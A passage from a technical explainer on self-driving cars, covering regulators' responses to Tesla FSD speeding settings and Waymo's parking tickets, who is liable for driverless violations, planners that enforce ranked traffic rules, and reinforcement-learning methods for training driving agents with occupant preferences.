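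All of this applies whether or not the driver asked for speed. NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible for obeying the law, but asks whether the system acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no chance to intervene. In a later request for information, NHTSA treats any response to signals, signs or lane markings that may be a traffic violation as an alleged defect. A car can therefore have a defect even when the driver gets the ticket.

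By early December 2025 NHTSA had counted at least 80 violations, from 62 complaints by drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports. The case was then still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage. The agency would normally move to an engineering analysis before pressing for a recall.

### Europe's cap on speeding

In Europe, two functions replaced the American profiles, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). "Speed Offset" lets the driver choose a speed above the legal limit, and "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's maximum to the flow of traffic. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, and several other countries followed. A spokesperson for Sweden's transport administration expected the country to vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the ability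 to speed. Finland and Norway also raised concerns.

In September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, asked the European Commission and EU governments to reject both functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that the offset is unlawful under the existing approval rules. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports Tesla's answer that the human driver remains ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

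On 3 November 2026, RDW said it had approved Tesla's request to cut the largest permitted excess over the speed limit from 50% to 10%, as reported in Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

| Speed limit | Top speed with a 50% margin | With a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 120 km/h | 180 km/h | 132 km/h |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is 2.25 times as long for a car 50% over the limit and 1.21 times as long for a car 10% over. The new cap removes most of the danger but still lets the car break the law. Tesla's case for exemptions rests partly on describing FSD's driving as a continuous optimisation that does not fit rules-based regulation. The cap undermines that argument because Tesla was able to set a numerical maximum speed and lower it, whatever the neural network had learned.

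The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the Commission has moved the meeting on EU-wide approval to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says that a vote is possible then and that Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving".

### When the car has the wrong limit

A 10% cap works only if the car identifies the speed limit correctly. In November 2026, several outlets, including Jalopnik (Woodard, *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, 2026), reported that FSD had been speeding and overtaking cyclists illegally. The reports were based on a July study by Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, which drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days.

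*Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones tested, averaging 44 km/h there. In 90% of the zones it displayed the wrong limit, typically 50 km/h, even though it had correctly identified the 30 sign moments before. It also failed to show the right limit on any of six cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars to overtake cyclists. It repeatedly tried to overtake anyway, and the supervising driver had to abort some attempts.

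Since the car read the signs correctly, it probably went wrong in working out where each sign applied. A zone sign covers every street until another sign ends the zone, so software that stops applying the limit at the next junction may fall back on the usual limit of 50 km/h. A 10% margin on that mistaken limit allows 55 km/h, which is 83% over the real limit of 30. Lowering the margin therefore does little to reduce this kind of speeding.

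The test was small, and the group that ran it has a cause to promote, although it also praised FSD for being cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists. In Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the group compares the display to "a passenger constantly reassuring the driver" that the limit is 50. RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, called it a learning system and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". The driver's responsibility is less reassuring when the system gives the driver the wrong speed limit.

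Speed limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those in school zones, add another difficulty. A researcher who spent 100 days with Tesla's FSD wrote in the University of Queensland's UQ News (2026) that it had trouble with school zones. In Tesla's own testing in six European cities, however, the car passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests.

Tesla's driverless taxis now face a similar complaint. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate them for exceeding posted limits in active school zones, and the agency opened a file on 9 October (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The file covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The petitioner submitted three videos as evidence. NHTSA has yet to decide whether to grant the petition, so it has not made a finding or opened a full investigation. If the allegation is true, nobody in the car can be blamed for failing to supervise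 it.

### Is it safer to match the traffic?

Tesla's main argument for exceeding the speed limit is that driving much slower than surrounding traffic is dangerous. If a car keeps to 50 km/h while everyone else drives at 60, a driver 30 m behind would reach it in about 11 seconds without braking or overtaking. If the car also drove at 60, the driver behind would not have to do either.

To support its request for an exemption, Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test fleet in which the car was exceeding the speed limit its system had determined. Excluding slow traffic left 680 samples, which Tesla calls "high-speed" cases, although the cut-off was only 25 km/h. In 98% of these, the car drove no faster than the median of the surrounding vehicles, and in the other 12 it drove no faster than the fastest one.

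These results show that the car was usually following other speeding drivers, but not that doing so was safe. Every sample had to include another vehicle going the same way, so the study leaves out speeding on empty residential streets. The samples also combine real speeding with cases where the system had mistakenly set the limit too low, so exceeding it may have been legal. Tesla emphasises these mistaken limits, but the study does not separate them from real speeding.

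The argument is strongest on motorways, where nobody is on foot and differences in speed cause much of the risk. In a town, higher speed does more harm than good. If a car braking from 50 km/h can just stop before reaching a child, the same car braking equally hard from 60 km/h would hit the child at 33 km/h. A regulator persuaded by the argument for motorways could allow a small offset on motorways and none in towns, but the regulator should decide, because the driver choosing the offset does not bear most of the risk.

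### Where the car stops

A passenger can choose an illegal stopping place at almost no risk to themselves. San Francisco's transport agency gave Waymo's driverless taxis 589 parking tickets in 2024. It gave them 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Fines for the 2025 and 2026 tickets totalled $957,008.

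Waymo's parking tickets rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in 2026. Its Bay Area fleet also grew, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, so it is unclear from these figures whether each car is parking worse. The company says it is cooperating with the city and learning from its mistakes.

Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* that about a quarter of the tickets, 2,038, were for stopping in transit zones. Other common reasons included obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes. Herger argues that the city is largely at fault, because parked private cars take up so much of the kerb that a taxi can seldom find a legal space near its passenger.

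Waymo gives two reasons for stopping in restricted zones, and they deserve different treatment. The Washington Times (2025) reports that most of its parking violations come after it drops off a rider, and that a car will typically use a restricted zone if the only alternative is a busy road or a place far from the rider's destination. Stopping in a busy traffic lane may be more dangerous than stopping in an empty loading zone, so a rulebook could reasonably rank the loading zone as the lesser violation. A long walk only inconveniences the passenger. If a legal space is 150 m away, the passenger loses about two minutes, while a taxi in a bus stop may delay a full bus. The newspaper also cites city data showing that transit workers lost more than two hours of service time in 2024 because of Waymo cars' illegal parking and collisions.

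The fines average about $115, which discourages illegal stops but doesn't prevent them, because a company that valued its passengers' convenience highly enough could keep paying. A better design would let passengers choose only among legal stopping places, which the app would show at booking along with the walk to each one. The app should ask before the trip because a car that waits for an answer on arrival is already blocking the street. Passengers who cannot walk far would need an exception, which the city should define.

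Some of the problem is also concentrated at a few addresses. Herger reports 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf and 369 at another two blocks away, together more than a tenth of the total. Waymo could mark both kerbs as forbidden, or the city could create a legal pick-up zone nearby. The same pattern appears in Austin, where The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* reports 64 tow-away violations among 83 citations. Repeated tickets in one place are hard to excuse, because a human taxi driver usually learns to avoid a spot after getting a ticket there, and a fleet can apply that lesson to every car at once.

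### Who answers for a violation

A driver using driver assistance is responsible for any traffic violation. RDW says that FSD is not self-driving and that the driver must always remain in control, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the owner's manual, makes the driver responsible for safe operation at all times. Holding the driver responsible is fairest for a setting like Speed Offset, where the driver chooses a number and can see the result. It is less fair when a profile sets the speed or the car adjusts its own maximum speed to the traffic.

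The manufacturer still has design duties under the UN's regulation on assistance systems, and NHTSA can order a recall regardless of what the driver agreed to. An illegal setting remains illegal to sell even if the manual warns drivers about it.

An ADS leaves no driver to blame, and the law has been slow to adjust. When The Washington Times wrote about Waymo in March 2025, California police could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, so parking tickets were one of the few ways to fine it. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, found that in September 2026 police and state governments were still working out how to punish the companies.

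| Situation | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver, while the manufacturer answers for defects and unlawful design |
| ADS in California | The manufacturer, through a notice of noncompliance |
| ADS in Britain, with a person able to take over | The company behind the system, for how the car drives |
| ADS in Britain, with nobody able to take over | That company and a licensed operator |

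California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 and effective from July 2026, lets police officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. The notice goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants the permits these cars need and can restrict or suspend them. Losing a permit would hurt a robotaxi company far more than an ordinary traffic fine.

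Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for each authorised system, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. A "user-in-charge", meaning someone aboard who could take control, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The Act treats a car as driving legally if its risk of committing traffic infractions is acceptably low. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

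The UN rules approved in June 2026, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and Regulation No. 185, also require the manufacturer to show that the car complies with traffic rules. That would be hard if a setting let a passenger make the car exceed the speed limit.

Unlike a driver who selects the Mad Max setting, a passenger who asks a driverless taxi to hurry is not driving, so the company cannot pass on responsibility by pointing to the request. The company therefore has good reason to cap every setting at the legal limit and to refuse requests to stop in a bus zone.

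## Building a planner that respects the priorities

A car can enforce a speed cap with one comparison, but enforcing a full priority order takes much more work. The order can rank any two trajectories, but it doesn't provide a way to find a good one. The car could follow infinitely many trajectories over the next few seconds, and the planner has about a tenth of a second to pick one before it has to plan again.

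### Four levels of decision

Engineers usually split the work into levels, each of which passes a narrower problem to the next. The rates below are typical.

| Level | What it decides | How often | Demands that enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Which streets to take | At the start, and after a closure | Access restrictions, a wish for a faster or straighter route |
| Manoeuvre | Wait, follow, pass or change lane | About once a second | Right of way, lane markings, liking for lane changes |
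| Trajectory | Exact path and speed | About ten times a second | Clearance, speed limit, comfort, preferred gap |
| Safety supervisor | Accept the trajectory or replace it | For every trajectory | Collisions, grip and braking limits |

In the van example, the route level could have sent the car down another street. The manoeuvre level chooses between waiting and passing, and the trajectory level sets how far the car crosses the line and how fast it goes. The supervisor then checks the result for collisions. Preferences should not affect this check, because it exists to catch mistakes made at the levels above.

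The planner's levels have to share one priority order. If the manoeuvre level selects passing because the passenger is late, the trajectory level can only choose how far to cross the solid line, even if its own rules rank the line above lateness. It is safer to plan a full trajectory for each manoeuvre and then compare the trajectories' violation scores, although this multiplies the computation required.

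Some vehicles need fewer levels. *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Halder and Althoff, 2022) describes a planner for a driverless shuttle from the supplier ZF that follows a fixed path. The planner sets only the speed, so if a van were parked on the path, the shuttle would have to wait until someone moved the van.

### Searching for the least violation

One way to find the least bad trajectory is minimum-violation planning, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) covers under the name "minimum-violation synthesis". It treats driving as a shortest-path problem on a graph. Each node is a possible state of the car, such as a position and speed at a given time, and each edge is a short stretch of driving between two states. Each edge has a list of violation scores instead of a length, with one score per priority level, highest first. The planner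 adds up the lists along each path and compares the totals lexicographically.

Ordinary shortest-path algorithms still work with these lists, but only if a path's score is the sum of its segments' scores. In that case, if path A beats path B to some node, adding the same onward stretch to both leaves A ahead, so the planner can discard B at once. If each score records only the worst moment, as standard robustness does, the planner may discard the better path. Suppose two paths reach the same node with scores of (3, 0) and (2, 5). The planner keeps the second. If the road ahead then forces a violation of 4 on the first rule, the scores become (4, 0) and (4, 5), and the discarded path would have been better.

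Halder and Althoff avoid this problem by adding up each violation over time.

*Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* (2020) points out that an "always" rule, once broken, can never be satisfied again, so a simple true-or-false version adds no penalty for a second violation. It therefore resets the rule after each violation, so that overtaking on the right twice incurs twice the penalty.

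*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) presented an early version for cars. The algorithm takes a model of the car's motion, a destination, a map of lanes and obstacles, and the ranked rules. It picks random positions, links each one to nearby nodes, and reroutes existing paths whenever going through a new node would reduce the violation. Staying off the pavement ranked first, and not crossing a solid line ranked second. Driving in the correct direction and not crossing a dotted line shared third place. The algorithm rejects any path through an obstacle.

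In one simulation, the first path found scored (0, 2, 48.1), meaning the car stayed off the pavement but crossed a solid line twice. After a few more minutes of searching, the score was (0, 1, 25.2), with only one crossing. Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that the search converges on the best path as the number of samples grows without limit, provided that the destination is reachable. The proof does not cover how good the path is after a tenth of a second. They also ran the method on a golf cart in Singapore, which overtook a stalled car. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (2020) later made the search more efficient for rules written in a restricted form of temporal logic.

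Halder and Althoff replaced random positions with a regular grid of positions, speeds and times covering the next six seconds. Their planner searches this grid with A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising paths first. To compare two paths, it checks the 32 rules in order of priority and stops at the first one on which the paths differ. Stopping early reduced rule evaluations by 29% to 63%, but computing time by only 11% to 14%, because the slowest checks are for collisions, which rank near the top.

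The method finds the best speed profile on the grid, given a forecast of the surrounding traffic. This guarantee can fail with the stop-sign rule, because a node records only position, speed and time, and the rule depends on whether the car has already stopped. If two profiles reach the same node and only one includes a stop, the planner may discard the one it will need. Reyes Castro and colleagues avoid this by storing the state of each rule in the node, which makes the graph larger.

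A correct search can also carry out a questionable ranking. In one of Halder and Althoff's scenarios, the shuttle is waiting at a red light and blocking an emergency vehicle. Making way for the vehicle ranks 6th and obeying the red light ranks 22nd, so the shuttle edges into the junction, which is sensible. But the acceleration limit for the shuttle's mission ranks 17th, also above the red light. Taken literally, this means the shuttle should run a red light if it could stop only by braking harder than that limit. Halder and Althoff simplified some rules and do not claim that the set is legally correct.

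### Solving for one objective at a time

Sequential optimisation applies the lexicographic order directly. The solver finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule, adds that value as a constraint, then minimises violation of the second rule, and so on down the list. With *N* rules, it solves *N* problems in every planning cycle.

Suppose the car has decided to pass the van. It has to choose how far to cross the line, *x* metres, and its speed, *v*, between 1 and 8 m/s. Staying inside the lane leaves a gap of 0.4 m, so crossing by *x* leaves 0.4 + *x*. The required gap is 0.5 + 0.1*v*. The rules, in order of priority, are clearance (any shortfall in the gap), lane keeping (*x*) and progress (8 − *v*).

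1. The solver can reduce the clearance violation to zero, for example with *x* = 0.9 at 8 m/s. It therefore adds the constraint *x* ≥ 0.1 + 0.1*v*.
2. The smallest *x* that meets this constraint is 0.2 m, at 1 m/s. The solver adds the constraint *x* = 0.2.
3. The two constraints together now limit *v* to 1 m/s, so the progress violation is 7.

The car passes the van at less than walking pace to avoid going another 70 cm over the line. Reordering the priorities, or sorting lane violations into bins, makes the car drive very differently.

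| Order | Distance over the line | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, lane keeping, progress | 0.2 m | 1 m/s |
| Clearance, progress, lane keeping | 0.9 m | 8 m/s |
| Clearance, lane keeping in half-metre bins, progress | 0.5 m | 4 m/s |

This problem is simple enough to solve exactly. Real planning problems have many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. A solver that optimizes only for the top rule may stop at a local optimum that is poor for the lower-priority rules, and the later steps cannot undo this.

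Penlington and colleagues demonstrated this with 15 variants of a scene in which a car cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. Stopping behind the car and moving into the free left lane could both satisfy the top three rules, but changing lanes better satisfied the fourth, which covers arriving on time. The sequential planner stayed behind the jam in all 15 variants. They also tested the planner in 150 ordinary scenes, and in two it left the road and stopped.

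### Relaxing rules until a solution exists

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) instead starts by treating every rule as a hard limit, then relaxes the least important ones until a solution exists. The method's inputs are a model of the car, a reference path such as the middle of the lane, the ranked rules, and limits on quantities such as jerk and steering.

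The method enforces each limit with a control barrier function, *b*, which measures the remaining margin and is positive while the car obeys the rule. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left:

rate of change of *b* ≥ −*kb*.

With *k* = 0.5 per second, a car with 10 m to spare beyond its required clearance may close the gap at up to 5 m/s, and one with 2 m to spare at up to 1 m/s. The margin can approach zero but never fall below it. The planner controls jerk, which affects the gap only through acceleration and speed, so the method applies a similar condition to each of these in turn. At any moment the conditions are linear in the commands, so the planner only has to solve a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

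If no solution exists, the method tries relaxing combinations of rules in order of priority. For three priority classes, with A the lowest, it relaxes A, then B, then A and B together, then C, and so on. *N* classes have up to 2^*N* combinations, and each attempt has to cover the whole scenario. A ten-second scenario in steps of 0.1 seconds requires solving 100 quadratic programs. At the reported speed of just under 0.01 seconds each, an attempt takes about a second, and trying all 64 combinations of six classes would take about a minute. Running them in parallel would shorten this.

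The car obeys every unrelaxed rule throughout, provided that it starts within the limits, the model is accurate and every quadratic program has a solution. The last condition is the weak point, because each program covers only the present moment. The car can therefore reach a state where the program has no solution, even though planning further ahead would have avoided it. The method would then relax a rule that the car could have obeyed with a better plan.

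The method is also cautious because it overestimates the size of vehicles. The distance between two rectangles does not change smoothly, so Xiao and colleagues cover each vehicle with overlapping circles. With three circles, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide needs a radius of 1.17 m, which extends 27 cm beyond the car on each side. This could make a passable gap beside the van appear too small.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenes. In the first two, letting the car drive below the minimum speed was enough. In the third, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle, and the car stopped behind it. Stopping was correct under the ranking because it broke only the lowest rule. They thought it might be undesirable, though, so they also relaxed the lane-keeping rule, and the car drove past.

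### Turning the order into one function

No single function can reproduce a lexicographic order on continuous scores. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, get around this by ranking trajectories only by which rules they satisfy. *N* rules have just 2^*N* combinations of satisfied and broken, and one function can rank a finite number of combinations. Their rank-preserving reward is

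*R* = Σ [*a*^(*N*−*i*+1) · step(*ρ*ᵢ) + *ρ*ᵢ/*N*].

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the robustness of rule *i*, with rule 1 the most important, and the step function is 1 if the trajectory satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The constant *a* must exceed 2, and each robustness value must lie between −*a*/2 and *a*/2. With *a* = 2.01 and three rules, satisfying rules 1, 2 and 3 earns 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 points. A trajectory that satisfies only rule 1 gets 8.12, while one that satisfies only rules 2 and 3 gets 6.05. The average robustness cannot close this gap of 2.07, because it differs by at most 2.01 between trajectories. The same argument works for any number of rules.

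The planner first builds a tree of rough trajectories. At each of five points in time, it branches into six actions, which combine hard acceleration or hard braking with steering left, right or straight ahead. This produces 7,776 trajectories. The planner takes the one with the highest reward and improves it through ten small adjustments, each following the slope of the reward function.

In simulation, the car changed lanes to avoid a stationary vehicle when the next lane was free and used the shoulder when it was not. If the car was going slowly enough, it stopped instead. Veer and colleagues used the same tuning in every scene.

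The reward has two weaknesses. First, it ranks trajectories by whether they break a rule and takes little account of how badly. It ranks a crash at 10 m/s within the lane above a crash at 2 m/s over a dashed line, because both break the collision rule but only the second also breaks a lane rule. Splitting the collision rule into several rules with increasing impact speeds would fix this.

The other problem is that a step function has no slope for the planner to follow, so the planner uses a smooth curve instead, which the proof does not cover. Suppose one trajectory narrowly satisfies rule 1 (*ρ* = 0.02) but clearly breaks rule 2 (−0.5), while another narrowly breaks rule 1 (−0.02) but clearly satisfies rule 2 (0.5). If we leave out rule 3 and use the steepness from Veer and colleagues' illustration of the curve, the first trajectory scores about 5.1 and the second about 7.1. The planner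 would choose the second, which breaks the more important rule. An engineer can guard against this by requiring trajectories to satisfy the important rules by a small margin.

Penlington and colleagues propose Lexicographic Descent, which takes the size of each violation into account. It minimises a weighted sum of the violations and gradually raises the weight of each rule relative to the one below. The lower rules can help the solver avoid poor solutions early on, before the higher rules dominate. With unlimited steps, the method provably reaches a point where no small change reduces the violation of the top rule, the same guarantee that sequential optimisation gives. The proof assumes that the rules are smooth and the set of possible commands is convex.

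In the driving tests, the weights moved slowly toward a strict order. After *k* steps, each rule's weight was (*k* + 1)^(1/8) times that of the rule below. The planner stopped after 480 steps, when this ratio was only about 2.2, so the fifth rule still had nearly 5% of the weight of the first. Reaching a ratio of 10 would take 100 million steps. Raising the ratio faster can make the planner miss the best solution. On a simple test problem with 10,000 starting points, a slow schedule always found it, while the fastest found it only 2.5% of the time.

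The method tied with sequential optimisation in 117 of the 150 ordinary scenes. In the traffic-jam scene, it changed lanes in 14 of the 15 variants and did better than the sequential planner in 13. In one of the other two, it briefly exceeded the speed limit by 1.15 m/s, and in the other, the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder. Its violation of the collision and clearance rule averaged 0.0038 over the 15 variants, compared with 0.00006 for the sequential planner. A developer who cares most about the worst case might therefore prefer the sequential planner, which stayed behind the jam.

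### How these planners fail

The planner plans from scratch about ten times a second, so it can alternate between two nearly equal plans, which causes jitter. Suppose passing violates the top rule by 0.020 and waiting violates it by 0.021. A little sensor noise can reverse their order from one cycle to the next, however much they differ on lower-priority rules. The driving log will show steering or braking that keeps reversing, and the passenger will feel the car hesitate.

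Starting each search from the previous plan reduces jitter, and so does penalizing changes of plan. Reyes Castro and colleagues used a related penalty for crossing a dotted line. In a scene with two obstacles, the car stayed out of its lane between them because that scored 84.1, while returning to its lane would have scored 87.4 (lower is better). Like a preference ranked below a continuous comfort score, a switching penalty at the bottom of a rulebook would hardly ever take effect, because plans rarely tie on the rules above it. Scores for those rules therefore need to be grouped into bins. The penalty also must not delay a change of plan that avoids a collision.

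When the planner freezes, the log shows a stationary car and a growing delay, even though the car could safely have moved. To find the cause, a developer can write out the missing manoeuvre by hand and score it with the rulebook. If it ranks below waiting, as in Xiao and colleagues' third scene, the ranking is wrong, and a blockage rule that takes effect after thirty seconds would help. If it ranks above waiting, as the lane change did in the traffic-jam scene, the solver missed it and needs better starting points. The forecast can also cause freezing if it is so cautious that every gap seems occupied.

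Wrong forecasts undermine all these methods. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner knows how other traffic will move, and Halder and Althoff take the predicted movements as given. In Penlington and colleagues' tests, the other vehicles replayed recordings and could not react to the car.

Strict priorities make forecasting errors more serious, because the planner uses up any spare margin on a higher rule to improve a lower one. All three solutions in the van example leave exactly the required gap, so if the van is 10 cm closer than the car estimated, all three break the clearance rule. Developers can detect this by comparing the planned violation scores with those of the trajectory the car drove. They can then add a margin or plan for several possible futures, though with too much caution the car may freeze again. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under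 Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to this problem.

A safety supervisor can also act lawfully but harshly. If it steps in only when a car travelling at 50 km/h has 14 m left to stop, the car has to brake at about 7 m/s². The passengers will find this very unpleasant, and the driver behind may not stop in time. In the log, hard braking will coincide with the supervisor's interventions. Acting earlier allows gentler braking but causes more false alarms. One compromise is for the planner to start braking moderately at an earlier threshold and to keep full braking as a last resort.

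The planner can also cause harsh braking. When Halder and Althoff's shuttle approached a bus stop too fast, it braked hard because safe distance ranks 7th, while the rule against abrupt braking ranks 23rd and comfort ranks even lower. Braking hard was reasonable at that point, but a good planner would have slowed down sooner.

### Where planners stand now

| Planner | Ranked rules | Reported computing time | Tests |
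|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes Castro and colleagues | Up to 4 | Seconds to minutes in simulation | Simulation, and a golf cart at about 10 km/h |
| Xiao and colleagues | 8 | Under 10 ms per quadratic program | 3 simulated scenes |
| Halder and Althoff | 32 | 30 to 94 ms per plan | 3 benchmark scenes, speed only |
| Veer and colleagues | 6 or 7 | 91 to 105 ms per plan on average | 6 simulated scenes |
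| Penlington and colleagues | 5 | Not reported | 165 simulated runs based on recorded traffic |

Planners published in 2026, such as TORC's tiered controller and the binned method from Halder, Kiltz and their co-authors, still only approximate a strict priority order. The rulebooks in the table are much smaller than the roughly 200 rules that Censi and colleagues think complete coverage would need. None of the tests combined a rulebook of that size with traffic that reacts to the car.

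A two-stage design like Veer and colleagues' is a good starting point for building a planner today, with one change. The first stage has a finite list of candidates, so the planner can compare their violation scores exactly, rule by rule, without combining them into one number. The second stage can then refine the best candidate using a smooth approximation, and the planner can discard the refined version if it ranks lower under the exact comparison.

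## Training a learned driver on several objectives

A learned driving agent gets its priorities from the recordings it imitates and from whatever its developers reward during training, whereas engineers write down the priorities of a hand-built planner. A developer who wants a learned agent to obey the law, drive smoothly and suit its occupant therefore has to build all three goals into the training.

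### What imitation copies

In August 2023 Elon Musk livestreamed a drive in a Tesla running version 12 of FSD, which he said had no line of code telling it to stop at a stop sign. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reported that the car slowed for one stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that only 0.5% of human drivers actually stop at stop signs. At that rate, 1,000 recordings of ordinary drivers at stop signs would contain about five lawful stops. Musk said Tesla had trained the system specially to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

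Stop signs were still a weak point in Tesla's 2025 tests in six European cities. The car passed 99.2% of junction tests but only 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests. A test counted as a failure if the safety driver stepped in, for safety or to prevent a traffic violation, so some of the 191 failures may not have involved rolling stops.

Speeding gets into the training data the same way. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, the dataset whose comfort limits many benchmarks use.

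Recordings also leave out most mistakes, and therefore most recoveries. *SAFER* (2026) describes how this makes errors compound. Once the agent drifts away from the recorded situations, it has no example of how to get back, so its next action is likely to be worse.

Another problem is causal confusion, in which the agent responds to something that merely accompanies the expert's action. *PADriver* (Kou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a language-model driver on a simulated motorway. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing, so a model that sees its own recent actions can do well in training by repeating them. The model completed 6 of 30 test drives with those actions in its input and 17 of 30 without them.

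### Adding rewards after imitation

Reinforcement learning can help with all of this, because the agent tries actions and learns from a score instead of from examples. It can find out what happens after a mistake, and the score can penalise speeding even if every recorded driver speeds. Learning to drive from scratch this way takes an enormous number of attempts, so developers often train the agent by imitation first and then refine it with reinforcement learning.

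Tang and colleagues first trained a model to predict how people drive. They then had it propose several trajectories for each scene, while a frozen copy of the model controlled the other vehicles so that they would react. Software scored each trajectory with a reward that multiplies two parts:

reward = (1 if the car stays on the road and hits nothing, otherwise 0) × (weighted sum of comfort, progress and speed-limit compliance).

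A collision eliminates the reward no matter how comfortable the ride was, but speeding lowers only one term of the sum, so enough extra progress can make up for it.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes a trajectory more likely if it scores above its group's average. The standard version also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, and Tang and colleagues found that this hides serious failures. The following example has two groups of four trajectories.

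| Group | Rewards | Worst trajectory, standard GRPO | Worst trajectory, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crash | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0 | −1.73 | −0.675 |
| One slightly rough ride | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.88 | −1.73 | −0.015 |

Standard GRPO scales rewards by each group's own standard deviation, so it discourages the crash and the rough ride equally. After the imitation stage, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so training drifted toward improving comfort. Tang and colleagues instead scale rewards by the same constant in every group, which in this example makes the crash count 45 times as much as the rough ride.

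Refinement can also weaken what the agent learned from people, so many developers keep a term that penalises departures from human driving. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) points out that imitation and rewards still alter the same network, and proposes running the two in parallel instead.

### One agent for many preferences

A single reward fixes the trade-off between speed and comfort during training, so changing the trade-off requires retraining. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead keeps the rewards in a vector, with one number per objective, and the agent's network takes the occupant's preference weights as an extra input. The weights can therefore change at any time without retraining.

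Suppose the agent is behind a slow car and predicts a future reward of 8 for speed and 3 for comfort if it overtakes, or 4 and 6 if it follows. With weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for comfort, overtaking is worth 6.5 and following 4.6, so the agent overtakes. If the passenger swaps the weights, overtaking is worth 4.5 and following 5.4, so the agent stays behind. The agent learns to choose for all weightings by practising with random weights and by relearning from old drives as if the weights had been different.

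*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) describes such an agent, built at the University of Bonn and trained in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Ten times a second, the agent receives a camera image with a label on every pixel (such as "road" or "vehicle"), the car's motion, the speed limit, the next waypoint and four preference weights. It then sets the steering and the throttle or brake. Its reward has five parts.

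| Part of the reward | What it encourages | Who sets the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Progress along the route, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road or lane, and speeding | Fixed |
| Aggressiveness | Strong acceleration and fast turning | Occupant |
| Comfort | Low jerk and small changes in speed and steering | Occupant |
| Speed | Staying close to a target based on the speed limit | Occupant |
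| Efficiency | Light throttle at a good speed | Occupant |

The speed objective is well designed, because the target depends on the limit and raising its weight should not reward speeding.

At a T-junction, the car reached 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all the weight on comfort. Lateral acceleration was 0.9 m/s² in the comfort setting but peaked at 4.2 m/s² in the aggressive one, more than twice the level that people in the motion simulator called terrible. In 480 further drives, jerk fell as the comfort weight rose and increased with the aggressiveness weight.

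The driving itself was poor. Surmann and colleagues trained ten agents and tested each on seven routes with 540 sets of weights. On average, the agents completed 57% of a route and scored 42% on a measure that also deducts points for collisions, speeding and lane violations. The researchers left traffic lights out of the study, and the agents ignored them. Surmann and colleagues conclude that the agent adapts while still avoiding collisions reliably, but they average the collision figures over all the weightings, so the figures don't show whether an aggressive setting is much more dangerous than a comfortable one.

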